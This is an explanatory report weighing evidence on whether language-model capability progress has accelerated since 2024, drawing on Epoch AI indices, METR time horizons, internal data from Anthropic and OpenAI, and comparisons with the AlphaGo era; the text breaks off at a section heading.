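On most broad tests, language models have improved roughly twice as fast since 2024 as in the two years before. The increase remains when researchers correct for more frequent releases. It is much less certain that the rate is still rising. The main evidence for that comes from unreleased models at one company, and figures on everyday research work at OpenAI and Google show far lower ability than the tests suggest.

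### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI published a study of the question in April 2026, using four measures of capability. The first was the ECI, which Epoch extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5. The second was METR's 50% time horizon, converted to logarithms so that a constant doubling time appears as a straight line. Epoch built the other two, one from several mathematics tests and one from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems.

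Epoch then fitted eight curves to each measure. In the curves' formulas, y is the score and t is the number of years since the first observation. The fitting procedure sets the other values.

| Curve | Formula or shape | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | The rate never changed |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and the rest | Reasoning models brought a jump, a new rate or both |
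| Piecewise linear | A line with at most one break | The rate changed once at most |
| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | The rate keeps rising, but by less each year |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | The rate keeps rising, more steeply if p is large |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | The rate grows by the same percentage each year |
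| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite at time t₀ |

A flexible curve can follow past scores closely and still predict new ones badly, so Epoch judged the curves on data outside the fit. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to scores up to June 2024 and compared the curve's predictions with the scores of later models. It then added the next observation, refitted the curve and predicted again, repeating this through the data. Epoch mainly looked at predictions up to six months ahead, a period it had chosen in advance. It squared the errors, averaged them and took the square root, which gives large errors extra weight.

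More frequent releases could distort this comparison. Suppose the score of a laboratory's best internal model rises steadily by 12 points a year. With yearly releases, the best public score is on average six points behind the internal one. With monthly releases, it is only half a point behind. Switching from yearly to monthly releases would add 5.5 points to the average public score even if research went no faster.

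To avoid this, Epoch drew a straight line from each record score to the next and used it to assign a value to every day. If one record is 130 and the next, sixty days later, is 132, the value on day 30 is 131. The yearly and monthly releases in the example then lie on the same line, and a month with five launches counts no more than a month with one. Epoch also ran the analysis on record-setting models alone, on the best available score each day, and on the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its main conclusions were the same in all four versions.

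Progress sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across the three. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. However, several of the curves with a steadily rising rate predicted individual measures about as well, so Epoch could not determine an exact growth rate.

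This is good evidence against a constant rate since 2023, but the three measures aren't independent. The ECI probably includes some of the tests in the mathematics index. The reasoning split also benefited from hindsight, since reasoning models were already known to have been important by April 2026. Epoch adds that the split isn't clean, because laboratories also began using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer within the same few months.

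WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. On this test, models get only five attempts to write working code and cannot use outside tools. Laboratories have not focused their recent training on such conditions, which may be why progress did not speed up. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

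Epoch warns that the gains it found are concentrated in mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and laboratories have deliberately worked on them. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

### A faster rate or a rising one?

A rate of improvement can go up once and stay at the new level, or it can keep going up. Suppose a score rises by 14 points in one year. At a constant rate, it will have risen by 28 points after two years and 42 after three. If each year's gain is instead 50% larger than the last, the totals are 35 and 66.5. A leading model's score on the ECI has a margin of error of about three points either way, so the two paths would be hard to tell apart until well into the second year.

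In an earlier study, Epoch AI tested the simplest version of the first possibility, a single change of rate. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend to the 17 record-setting models among 149 from December 2021 to December 2025. Of the 5,000 dates it tried for the bend, 8 April 2024 fitted best. The ECI rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it. Epoch repeated the calculation on random resamples of the data. In the middle 90% of results, the first rate was between 6 and 11 points a year, the second was between 13 and 18, and the second was between 1.3 and 3.1 times the first. Epoch cautions that the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

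If reasoning models caused the speed-up, the bend comes too early. Epoch's range for its date ends on 19 August, but OpenAI did not release the first reasoning model until September 2024. The method may explain the early date. It fits two lines that have to meet, so it cannot show a sudden jump, and the best fit to the high scores of late 2024 is a steeper line that starts sooner. The April 2026 study, which allowed for a jump, found one.

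Non-reasoning models may have sped up as well. On a later page, Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. But that 6-point average covers two very different years. The best non-reasoning score rose by 0.3 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11.1 points in the following year, up to GPT-4.5. Reasoning models still scored much higher, but by then non-reasoning models were improving almost as quickly.

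The public scores since September 2024 fit a constant rate well. GPT-5 was almost exactly on Epoch's trend line in August 2025. At 14 points a year, the line would reach 161.8 by 9 June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that day, and it scored 162.5. On this evidence, the rate went up in 2024 and then stayed roughly the same until at least the summer of 2026.

### METR's doubling times

METR's time horizon has also been growing faster, though how much faster depends heavily on the period. The table lists the doubling times that METR (2026) published in January with version 1.1 of its measurements. The last column is calculated from them.

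| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The three periods all end with the same recent models, but the trend from 2019 has the longest doubling time because it also includes the slower years before reasoning models. The trend from 2023 includes the long wait for a model clearly better than GPT-4. The trend from 2024 starts near the end of that wait, so it mostly covers the fast growth that followed. The shortest doubling time best describes how fast horizons grew in 2024 and 2025, but it is a risky basis for a forecast because it depends on few models and a favourable starting point. In an older version of METR's data, Epoch found that growth became only 40% faster from October 2024.

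METR's revisions have also changed individual estimates. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 91 minutes (range 46 to 163) in the data Epoch used. The current version of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives about 110 minutes. Version 1.1 used a larger collection of tasks, and METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had already measured. Most of the new estimates were within the old ranges. In March 2026 METR corrected its calculations again and cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which would lengthen the 89-day doubling time by only a few days.

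The larger problem is that the tasks are no longer hard enough to measure the best models. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its progress report for February (METR, 2026). Version 1.1 raised the number of tasks longer than that from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, but Claude Opus 4.6 could already solve some of the hardest.

METR put Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. The journalist Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that 12 hours was twice the estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was only two months older. But the lower end of the range is below GPT-5.2's estimate of about six hours, so Opus 4.6 may have been no better. At a doubling time of 131 days, going from 5 hours to 66 would take about 16 months. David Rein of METR stressed on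 Twitter that the measurement is "extremely noisy". Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

The next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, made this worse. METR estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks. Harder tasks would help, but timing skilled people on them could take several weeks per attempt.

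### Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI

The strongest evidence for continuing acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

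The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. By this index, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times. Including models from all developers gave a lower estimate of 1.4 times. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

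Anthropic was also catching up with its rivals. In Epoch's September edition, Anthropic's best released model was 3.1 points below the record at the end of September 2025, and by June 2026 Fable 5 held the record. A company that moves from behind to first place improves faster than the best score does, so Anthropic's 1.9 probably overstates how much the whole field sped up.

The estimate also depends on models the public cannot use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models whose training runs finished between July and October 2026. The estimate was about 1.7 times before METR added data from the newest models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there was one step up with Mythos and no other change. The unreleased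 models weaken that argument, and because of them, Epoch's straight line through the public scores doesn't disprove METR's conclusion.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI is the main cause, the feedback that Mollick described could keep the rate rising. METR saw no major obstacle to this over the next 12 months, but it had changed its view of the obstacles several times during the assessment.

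Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them, and said the company would publish its own analysis, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two more reasons METR gives for why its estimate may be too high: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which staff using the newest model said they worked up to 12 times as fast.

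OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is only 17% above Epoch's 14 points a year, and the two indexes may not match exactly. If OpenAI sped up in the past year, it sped up much less than Anthropic on this measure.

### Do the gains appear in real work?

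All these measures use tasks with clear instructions and answers that are easy to check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that these measures give a badly misleading picture of both current ability and future growth. He compares them with data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI agents doing research inside the companies.

Naam compares time horizons at 80% success. For the same models, estimates based on ECI scores are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best models of 1 September 2026, the estimate is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, implying internal horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart predict.

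The horizon for real work could be shorter than the horizon on tests and still grow at the same rate. If it were always 1/33 as long, both would double equally often, and real work would reach each level about five doublings later, or roughly two years if each doubling takes five months. Finding out whether the rate is lower requires measuring how the internal horizon grows.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) reports success rates that allow a rough estimate of that growth. The horizons in the last two rows come from a METR-style curve drawn through the two success rates for each month, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical task lengths.

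| Measure of research tasks at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Estimated 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's recent trends but faster than its trend since 2019. The 80% horizon hardly changed. This estimate is less certain, because the curve has to extend well below the shortest tasks in the data, but it is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's figures imply. So Naam is right that reliability on real work has improved slowly, while the length of task that agents complete about half the time has grown quickly. On METR's tests, however, the two horizons have grown at similar rates, as the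 critic Nathan Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph*.

Some of the change may come from the tasks rather than the models. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which work they give to agents as the models improved. The success rates understate the improvement if researchers now hand over harder tasks, and exaggerate it if they have learned which tasks agents do well. The rates also depend on what counts as success. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes the November figures as work completed without human intervention. But in OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention, according to Fortune (2026).

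Naam responds to three objections in an addendum. One is that some real tasks are impossible for reasons unrelated to their length, such as missing access to a system, which would keep success rates low even on very short tasks. If, hypothetically, 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, repeating the calculation without them would raise the 80% horizon for October from 16 minutes to about 34. This large correction would still explain only a small part of a 33-fold gap.

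Anthropic's lead among released models is too small to explain much of the 33-fold difference in horizons, although another objection to Naam's comparison is that it includes little or no data from the company. At five ECI points per doubling, that difference is about 25 points, and Fable 5 led OpenAI's best model by less than one. Anthropic's unreleased models may be further ahead, but the company has not published the success rates that would show how they do on its own research.

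The third objection, that the ECI may be the wrong measure for the comparison, is harder to dismiss. The long horizons in Naam's charts were converted from index scores and extend beyond the lengths that METR can measure reliably. Part of the gap could come from the conversion. If so, the forecasts are less reliable too, because they depend on the same kind of extrapolation.

There are also good reasons to expect a real gap. Witkin lists differences that METR itself has described between its tests and ordinary work. In the tests, a program can score every task, no other people or agents are involved, resources are seldom limited and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. WeirdML, which does limit attempts and tools, is the only measure in Epoch's study on which progress did not speed up. OpenAI's figures also vary greatly by kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved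 monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, published in May 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to the excitement over Mythos by arguing that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that METR's chart covers only software. These criticisms limit what a long horizon means, but they don't refute the rise in the rate of improvement, because METR has measured every model in the series by the same standard. OpenAI's internal data can't settle whether progress on real work has sped up since 2023, because they cover seven months of 2026 and there is no earlier rate to compare them with.

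Revenue reflects real use and has a longer record. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Combined growth could accelerate like this without any company growing faster than before. OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. Suppose two companies start with revenues of 90 and 10 and grow 3.5-fold and 10-fold every year. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year.

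## Can the AlphaGo era and the present be measured on one scale?

No measure of capability covers both AlphaGo and the language models of 2026. AlphaGo could only play Go, so it would have no score on the mathematics, programming and knowledge tests behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and language models seldom get a Go rating. Comparisons of the two periods therefore have to use substitutes, mainly training computation, how long benchmarks last before models solve them, and how long programs take to go from beginner to expert level. Only training computation has a continuous record from 2010 to the present, and it reflects the effort behind a program more than its ability.

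Elo and ECI both use an S-shaped curve, but the result of converting points from one to the other depends on which benchmark is chosen. AlphaGo gained about 1,000 Elo points a year between 2015 and 2017, which multiplied its odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 300 each year. The best ECI score rises by about 14 points a year, which multiplies the odds of solving a benchmark's tasks by 16 if the benchmark's steepness is 0.2 and by 270 if it is 0.4. Beating an opponent is also a different achievement from solving a problem.

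### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers can estimate it for both Go programs and language models, either from the size of the network and its training data or from the hardware and the length of the run. Epoch AI fitted a trend to 428 notable models since 2010 and reports that training compute grew 4.4 times a year, doubling about every six months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of about 2.7 million in ten years.

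Small differences in the yearly growth rate become large over a decade. The results table on the same Epoch page gives growth of 4.7 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.3 to 5.2. Over ten years, the low end of that interval compounds to a 2.2-million-fold increase and the high end to a 14-million-fold increase.

Newer estimates are similar. Our World in Data's *data-diff* (2026), an automatic log of changes to its copy of Epoch's database, lists a fitted growth rate of 4.3 times a year from 2010 to August 2026. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, gives a rate of 5 times a year since 2020 for frontier language models alone.

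| Estimate | Models | Growth per year | Ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to May 2024 | Notable models since 2010 | 4.1 times | 1.3 million times |
| Our World in Data, August 2026 | Notable models since 2010 | 4.3 times | 2.2 million times |
| Epoch AI, headline figure | Notable models since 2010 | 4.4 times | 2.7 million times |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | Frontier language models since 2020 | 5 times | 9.8 million times |

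On this measure, there is no clear break between AlphaGo's time and the present. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch tested whether growth had sped up. None of the accelerating trends it tested fitted the data on notable models reliably better than a constant growth rate, but Epoch could not rule out a speed-up.

The figure of 2.7 million applies to typical notable models, and AlphaGo was not typical. Epoch AI estimates that training the version that beat Lee Sedol took 1.9 × 10²¹ operations. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, the most of any known training run on Epoch AI's list. That is about 260,000 times as much, but only a tenth of the increase the trend would suggest for a decade, because AlphaGo was already so far above the trend. On Our World in Data's trend line, a typical notable model of October 2015 took about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations. AlphaGo Fan, the version that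 beat Fan Hui that month, and Grok 4 each took about 500 times the typical amount for their time.

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) treated AlphaGo as the start of a new era. In their data on 123 systems, compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and every six months afterwards. From late 2015, a separate group of models from large companies used 10 to 100 times more compute than the rest, and their compute then doubled about every ten months. The researchers picked these models by intuition and then found a statistical rule that matched their choices, and they say they are not confident in the distinction.

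### How two versions of AlphaGo affect the trend

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero have had an unusually large influence on estimates of how fast compute is growing. An early analysis by Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI found that compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or grew about 11-fold a year. AlphaGo Zero came near the end of that period, which made growth look very fast. Lyzhov, whose work Sevilla and colleagues summarise, used AlphaGo Zero as the starting point instead, which made growth look very slow. He found that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had needed only 1.5 times as much compute, and concluded that growth had stalled.

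Epoch AI excluded both versions from its 2024 study of frontier models. Both used most of their compute to play games that generated training data, so they were poor examples of how developers usually train models. Epoch also found that including them could distort the whole trend, because there are few frontier models.

Even without them, Epoch found strong evidence that growth in compute slowed after about 2018, to 4.2 times a year. With them, the later rate was 3.3 times a year. Over ten years, the lower rate would multiply compute by about 150,000 and the higher one by about 1.7 million. Epoch suggests that researchers could scale up quickly at first because their experiments before 2018 had been small for the hardware available, but that they needed large dedicated clusters beyond about 10²² operations. It says it is not confident in this explanation.

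Epoch AI's more recent table gives very different estimates for the two programs. It lists 6.5 × 10²⁰ training operations for AlphaGo Zero and 3.4 × 10²⁰ for AlphaGo Master, both fewer than for AlphaGo Lee. By these estimates, GPT-3 used about 480 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, whereas Lyzhov found a ratio of 1.5. The estimate for AlphaGo Zero has therefore fallen about 300-fold relative to GPT-3's, and Epoch AI's changelog does not explain why. Epoch AI says even the least certain figures in its database should be accurate to within a factor of 30.

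If the new figures are right, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were never outliers, and including them made the slowdown look larger only because the old figures were wrong. The milder slowdown found without them remains.

Even accurate compute figures would not measure ability. On the new estimates, AlphaGo Master took less than a fifth as much training compute as AlphaGo Lee and was far stronger. The open-source program KataGo later cut the compute needed to train a very strong Go program 40-fold, as the robotics researcher Eric Jang said on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Better methods have also improved language models, though Epoch attributes about two-thirds of their improvement over a decade to larger scale.

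Training compute also leaves out the computation a program uses when it runs. AlphaGo used a lot of it to search for moves, and reasoning models use a lot to write out their reasoning. When a company publishes no details about a model, Epoch sometimes infers its training compute from its benchmark results, according to Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* (2025). Those estimates aren't independent evidence of how compute relates to performance.

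### How long benchmarks last

Benchmarks measure ability, and some recent ones have lasted far less time than ImageNet, the photograph-recognition test of the 2010s. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) gives the best programs' error rate as 28.2% in 2010, 15.3% in 2012 and 4.5% in 2015. By 2017 it was about 2%. A program could make five guesses per photograph and was marked correct if any of them was right.

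FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve.

| Benchmark | Early best score | Later best score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 71.8% (2010) | about 98% (2017) | 7 years |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 months |
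| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | under 6 months |

Both recent comparisons are imperfect. Epoch corrected faulty FrontierMath problems between the two dates, so the scores come from different versions of the test. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% on the same day with software that used OpenAI's own method of managing the model's context.

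On a logarithmic scale, ImageNet errors fell at a roughly steady rate from 2010 to 2016, apart from a sudden drop in 2012 when neural networks arrived. The error rate fell by 13 percentage points in the first two years and by only 2.5 in the last two, but it roughly halved in each period. Constantin first wrote that progress in image recognition was slowing down, then corrected herself for this reason.

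The recent benchmarks started out much harder than ImageNet. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new test, and describes a test as obsolete at launch if they score 80%. The best models started not far below 80% on ImageNet, yet it lasted seven years. A low starting score should make a benchmark last longer, so initial difficulty does not explain why FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted only 14 months.

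The range of difficulty within a test could explain this rise. If a benchmark's tasks vary widely in difficulty, models solve them gradually. If the tasks are about equally hard, models fail nearly all of them at first, then solve most of them within a short time. Epoch's formula represents similar difficulty as a steeper curve. At 14 ECI points a year, scores on a benchmark with a steepness of 0.2 go from 5% to 95% in about two years, while a steepness of 0.4 shortens that to about one year. In 14 months, scores on the steeper benchmark would go from 5% to about 97%, which almost exactly matches the rise on FrontierMath Tier 4. The value of 0.4 is invented, but the example shows that scores can rise this fast even if the underlying progress doesn't accelerate.

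How soon AI systems do well on a benchmark also depends on how much deliberate effort goes into it. Researchers were already targeting benchmarks when they competed on ImageNet every year, but companies now spend far more on this, particularly in subjects with checkable answers. Systems may therefore do well on a mathematics test sooner than on an equally difficult test in another field.

These are also hand-picked examples, and benchmarks that fall quickly attract attention. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied a wider group of 60 text benchmarks. They count a benchmark as saturated when its scores can no longer separate the top five models, and measure this with an index:

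saturation = e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth scores divided by its standard error

Suppose the top model scores 90% and the fifth 86%. With 10,000 questions, the index is about 0.47, which the researchers call moderate. With 100 questions it is about 0.93, or very high, because the same gap could easily be chance. (They deliberately reduce the weight of test size, or the largest benchmarks would hardly ever count as saturated.)

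By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant. Larger tests and expert-written tests were saturated less often. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, though only four of the benchmarks had private questions.

The high share of young benchmarks that are already saturated fits the idea that tests now become saturated quickly, but the study does not show that they used to last longer. It recorded the state of each benchmark at one time, not when it became saturated. It also required recent results and, for most benchmarks, use in at least five company reports, so it left out tests that people had already abandoned. The index also depends on how close the leading companies' models are to each other, so a benchmark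 can count as saturated even when five equally good models all fail most of its questions.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how models solve a test's easy questions first, so those questions are the first to stop distinguishing between models. Errors in a test can also hold scores down, so scores can plateau even while models keep improving. Akhtar and colleagues cite SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark whose automatic checks rejected some correct solutions.

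### From beginner to champion

AI Impacts has tried a third approach, measuring how long programs took to go from the level of a human beginner to that of the best humans. At least in principle, this measure means the same thing for a board game as for a task involving photographs, unlike a benchmark's lifetime.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the start of the crossing to 1957, when a program was rated about 800, a beginner's level. The crossing ended in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2,902 and passed Garry Kasparov's 2,851, the highest human rating at the time. AI Impacts (2020) also gives a figure for English draughts, and its *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) covers StarCraft, a video game in which players command armies in real time.

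| Task | Beginner level | Expert level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| English draughts | – | – | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | about 2019 (strong professional, not superhuman) | about 21 |
| ImageNet photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The dates are uncertain. The 1957 chess rating comes from a chart that gives no source. For Go, Grace relied partly on a Go programmer's guesses, because early programs rarely played in tournaments and had no ratings. The end dates are also debatable. In another study, AI Impacts dates superhuman chess to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, which would shorten the period to 40 years.

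The ImageNet figure depends on a few people. AI Impacts set the beginner level at 19%, the median error rate of five people it asked to try the test. The expert level of 5.1% came from one trained annotator, the better of two. Unlike a beginner at Go, a "beginner" at recognising photographs has been practising all their life, so programs had a much smaller range of human skill to cross. Before 2012, they had needed at least 14 years to reach the beginner level.

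The tenfold difference between these figures mostly reflects the difference between the two tasks. It is little evidence that AI progress was slow in the age of board games and fast afterwards, because programs reached expert level on ImageNet in 2015, before they reached it in Go in 2017. Progress was also slow on some image tasks. Programs took about ten years to go from just below expert level to expert level at detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*.

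All the periods in the table ended by 2020, before ChatGPT and the language models that followed it. Extending the table is difficult because newer tests often don't cover one end of the human range. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* found that on some tasks researchers had compared programs only with experts, which makes it hard to say when the programs passed beginners. The problem is extreme on FrontierMath Tier 4, where a beginner would presumably solve nothing, so the rise from 5% to 97.6% can't be equivalent to the 30 years Go programs took to cross the human range. At most, it corresponds to the last part of that range, which AlphaGo and its successors also crossed quickly.

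### From one task to many

A measure based on a single task also misses one of the largest differences between the two periods, the range of tasks one system can do. In 2016, each system usually did one job, and a different job meant building or training another system. Now a single model can translate a letter, correct a spreadsheet and solve a geometry problem.

The subject areas that Epoch AI assigns to the models in its compute table show some of this change. All 15 systems from 2016 have a single area, such as games for AlphaGo, language for Google's translation model and vision for the image classifier Xception. The first entry with more than one area is OpenAI's CLIP, from January 2021, which connected pictures with text. Nine of the 22 models from 2025 have several, including GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. However, the table stops in September 2025 and leaves out models without a compute estimate.

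These labels understate how much broader the models have become. Google's 2016 translation system and DeepSeek-R1 are both listed under "language", though DeepSeek-R1 can write programs and work through mathematics as well as translate text.

Even the broadest game-playing systems of the 2010s were narrow. AlphaZero's method worked for chess, shogi and Go, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so each finished program could play only one.

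Suppose ten teams each build a program for a different task and improve its score by ten points. Later, one company releases a model that improves by ten points on each of the ten tasks. A chart of any one task looks the same in both cases, but in the second, a user gets all ten improvements from one program, and some ability at tasks nobody had built a system for.

There is no agreed unit for breadth. The number of tasks depends on how finely someone divides them. Translation among 100 languages could count as one task, or as 9,900 if each direction between each pair of languages counts separately. Counting benchmarks gives a rough idea of how many abilities companies now claim. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports on new models from 2022 to 2025, whereas AlphaGo's developers tested it on one game. But many benchmarks overlap, and a new one may test an ability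 that models already had.

Breadth also complicates the comparison of training compute. All of AlphaGo's compute went into one game, while a language model's is spread across everything it can do. Grok 4 used 260,000 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Lee, but that doesn't give it an equally large advantage at any particular task. It probably has no advantage at Go, because a model trained mostly on text gets little of the practice that made AlphaGo strong.

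### Which comparisons hold?

Compute gives a direct comparison of how quickly developers have scaled up training. The rate has been broadly similar since 2010, though growth at the frontier slowed somewhat around 2018. Benchmark lifetimes support the weaker claim that some very hard tests now last only months, but they don't show how much of the change comes from faster progress. The human-range figures can't settle the question either, because they stop in 2020 and differ more between tasks than between periods.

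For capability, it makes more sense to compare each field with its own past. Dividing a field's later rate of progress by its earlier rate gives a number without units, so a speed-up in Elo points can be compared with one in ECI points. Go programs improved several times faster after neural networks arrived than before, while language models have improved about twice as fast since 2024 as in the two years before. By this measure, progress accelerated more in the AlphaGo period, but only in Go.

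## Have breakthroughs like AlphaGo become rarer?

Milestones, or publicly recognised firsts, have not become rarer. Mathematics alone has had several in 2026, and the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November is arguably as remarkable as AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol. New methods are harder to count. The latest one that clearly changed the field, training language models to reason at length, dates from 2024, but there has been little time to judge newer ones. The evidence so far doesn't show that frequent releases conceal a shortage of new ideas, though they may.

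### Testing five advances

To count as a breakthrough, a method should have been new, other researchers should have later used it widely, and later advances should have depended on it. The last condition is the hardest to judge, because nobody can find out what researchers would have built without the method. The table gives one assessment of five well-known advances.

| Advance | New in method? | Widely reused? | Needed for what followed? |
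|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Partly, as a combination of known parts | In games and some science | For later game programs, but probably not for chatbots |
| Transformer (2017) | Yes | In nearly every large language model | Probably |
| Training from human feedback (2017) | Yes | In most chatbots | Probably, for chatbots that follow instructions well |
| Large-scale pre-training (2018–2020) | Mostly in its scale | In every leading language model | Yes |
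| Reasoning models (2024) | Partly | By all the leading companies | Probably, for the mathematics of 2026 |

The Transformer also built on earlier work. Translation networks already used attention, a technique for weighing the words of a text against one another, but they read one word at a time. The Transformer kept attention and dropped the word-by-word reading, so a computer could process a whole text at once during training. This made much larger training runs practical.

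Pre-training on next-word prediction was not new when OpenAI scaled it up. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the big breakthrough was "the realization that this recipe is good" (*Ilya Sutskever*, November 2025). If a breakthrough must be a new method, pre-training therefore doesn't qualify, although few people would leave it off a list of breakthroughs. Discovering how well a known method works can matter as much as inventing a new one.

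Training from human feedback is the clearest case of an idea that mattered more than model size. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. They showed people pairs of short clips, asked which was better, and trained a second network to predict their choices. In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to language models, and people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way and released it later that year.

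Reasoning models combined two existing techniques, reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning. Epoch AI found that these models then improved two to three times as fast as other models, so the combination still counts as a breakthrough if judged by its results.

Four of the five ideas date from 2016 to 2020, which could mean that new ideas are becoming rarer or that the importance of recent ones is not yet clear. The 2017 work on human feedback was not widely known before ChatGPT, and an equally important idea from 2025 might still look minor. The list was also chosen in hindsight and could have included others, such as diffusion models, which became the basis of most image generators after 2020.

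### What became of AlphaGo's methods

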